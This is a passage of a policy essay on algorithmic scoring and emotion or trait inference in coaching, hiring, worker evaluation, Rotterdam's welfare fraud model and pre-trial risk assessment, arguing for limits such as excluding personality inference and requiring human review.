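Private coaching is the easiest case. Suppose software tells a call-centre worker that she sounded impatient in three calls. She can play them and decide whether she agrees, so a wrong score wastes only a few minutes of her time. The results shouldn't be used to make decisions about her, so the vendor needs to keep them from her manager and delete them after, say, a month. The Commission's guidelines allow emotion recognition for personal training if the results don't reach human resources staff or affect the worker's position. But AB 1883 has no exception for coaching, so an employer in California probably couldn't provide the tool if it inferred her mood.

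An employer ranking applicants can use the score to award additional interviews automatically, but shouldn't use it to reject anyone automatically. Below the cut-off, the score should only advise reviewers, who should rate the applicant's answers before seeing it. If the employer can't pay for that, a partial lottery is more honest than a review in name only. However good the reviewers are, the employer should use the score only if it passes the validity and bias tests for that job.

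Friendliness scores should not be used in decisions about individual staff. A manager who worries that a worker is rude can listen to her serve customers, or read a complaint, and discuss what happened. Counting polite words across a whole restaurant might show that a new script isn't working, but counting them for each worker mostly rewards reciting the script and penalises whoever works the lunchtime rush. SB 947 would require corroboration if a manager relied primarily on such a score to discipline a worker, but it wouldn't obviously apply if he used the score to give her worse shifts. Waite's reporting suggests this is a real possibility.

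Rotterdam used a model from 2017 to 2021 to help choose which welfare recipients to investigate for fraud. WIRED and the newsroom Lighthouse Reports obtained the model and its training data for *Inside the Suspicion Machine* (2023). The model had 315 inputs, including caseworkers' views of people's appearance and of their ability to convince and influence others. For some written comments, the system recorded only whether a caseworker had written anything, so praise and criticism could count the same. The city suspended the model after its audit office criticised the risk of bias.

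Caseworkers supplied the impressions the model used, and investigators decided whether anyone had broken the rules. Neither helped a claimant whom the model had picked out because of an impression she didn't know about. Being investigated is a burden even for someone the investigators clear, because they may go through her bank statements or visit her home.

Suppose 5% of 10,000 claimants have received money they weren't entitled to, and a city investigates the 1,000 with the highest scores. If the score correlates at 0.30 with the underlying risk, about 120 of the 1,000 will have been overpaid. That is more than twice the 50 that a random sample would find, but the other 880 people would be investigated needlessly. The city should not have the system infer claimants' character at all. It can instead investigate specific discrepancies, such as unreported wages, along with a random sample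 of claimants. It should check the discrepancies before accusing anyone, because Australia's Robodebt scheme also began by matching records.

Pre-trial detention is the hardest case because the evidence for prediction is better and the stakes are higher. Judges must already guess whether someone will miss court or commit a crime if released. *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (Kleinberg et al., 2018) simulated decisions in New York City and estimated that ranking defendants by predicted risk could reduce the number jailed by up to 42% with no increase in crime. Human overrides don't reliably improve on the algorithm's recommendations. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) found that 90% of the judges studied did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, though the other 10% did better.

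These results concern predictions based largely on criminal and court records, so they don't support scoring a defendant's personality. The COMPAS questionnaire asks whether people agree with statements about treating others roughly. A defendant can easily guess the safe answer, and one who answers honestly may lose her freedom over an opinion. Even record-based tools can mislead when used in a new place. Wang and colleagues report that some areas using the Public Safety Assessment, a widely used risk tool, had rates of violent reoffending less than a tenth of those in its training data, which led to too many detentions.

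Courts could therefore exclude trait inference and let a low record-based score lead to automatic release for minor charges. Detention would still require a hearing, whatever the score, and the prosecution would have to present evidence there about what the defendant has done. This would achieve part of the gain in the New York simulation and limit the damage from an inaccurate score, but courts would also release a few dangerous people whom only the model identified.

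Predicting who will miss court may also be less useful than helping people attend. Fishbane, Ouss and Shah (2020) found that clearer summons forms and text-message reminders reduced missed court dates in New York City by 13% to 21%. Those cases involved low-level offences, so it is unclear how much reminders would help people judges now detain.
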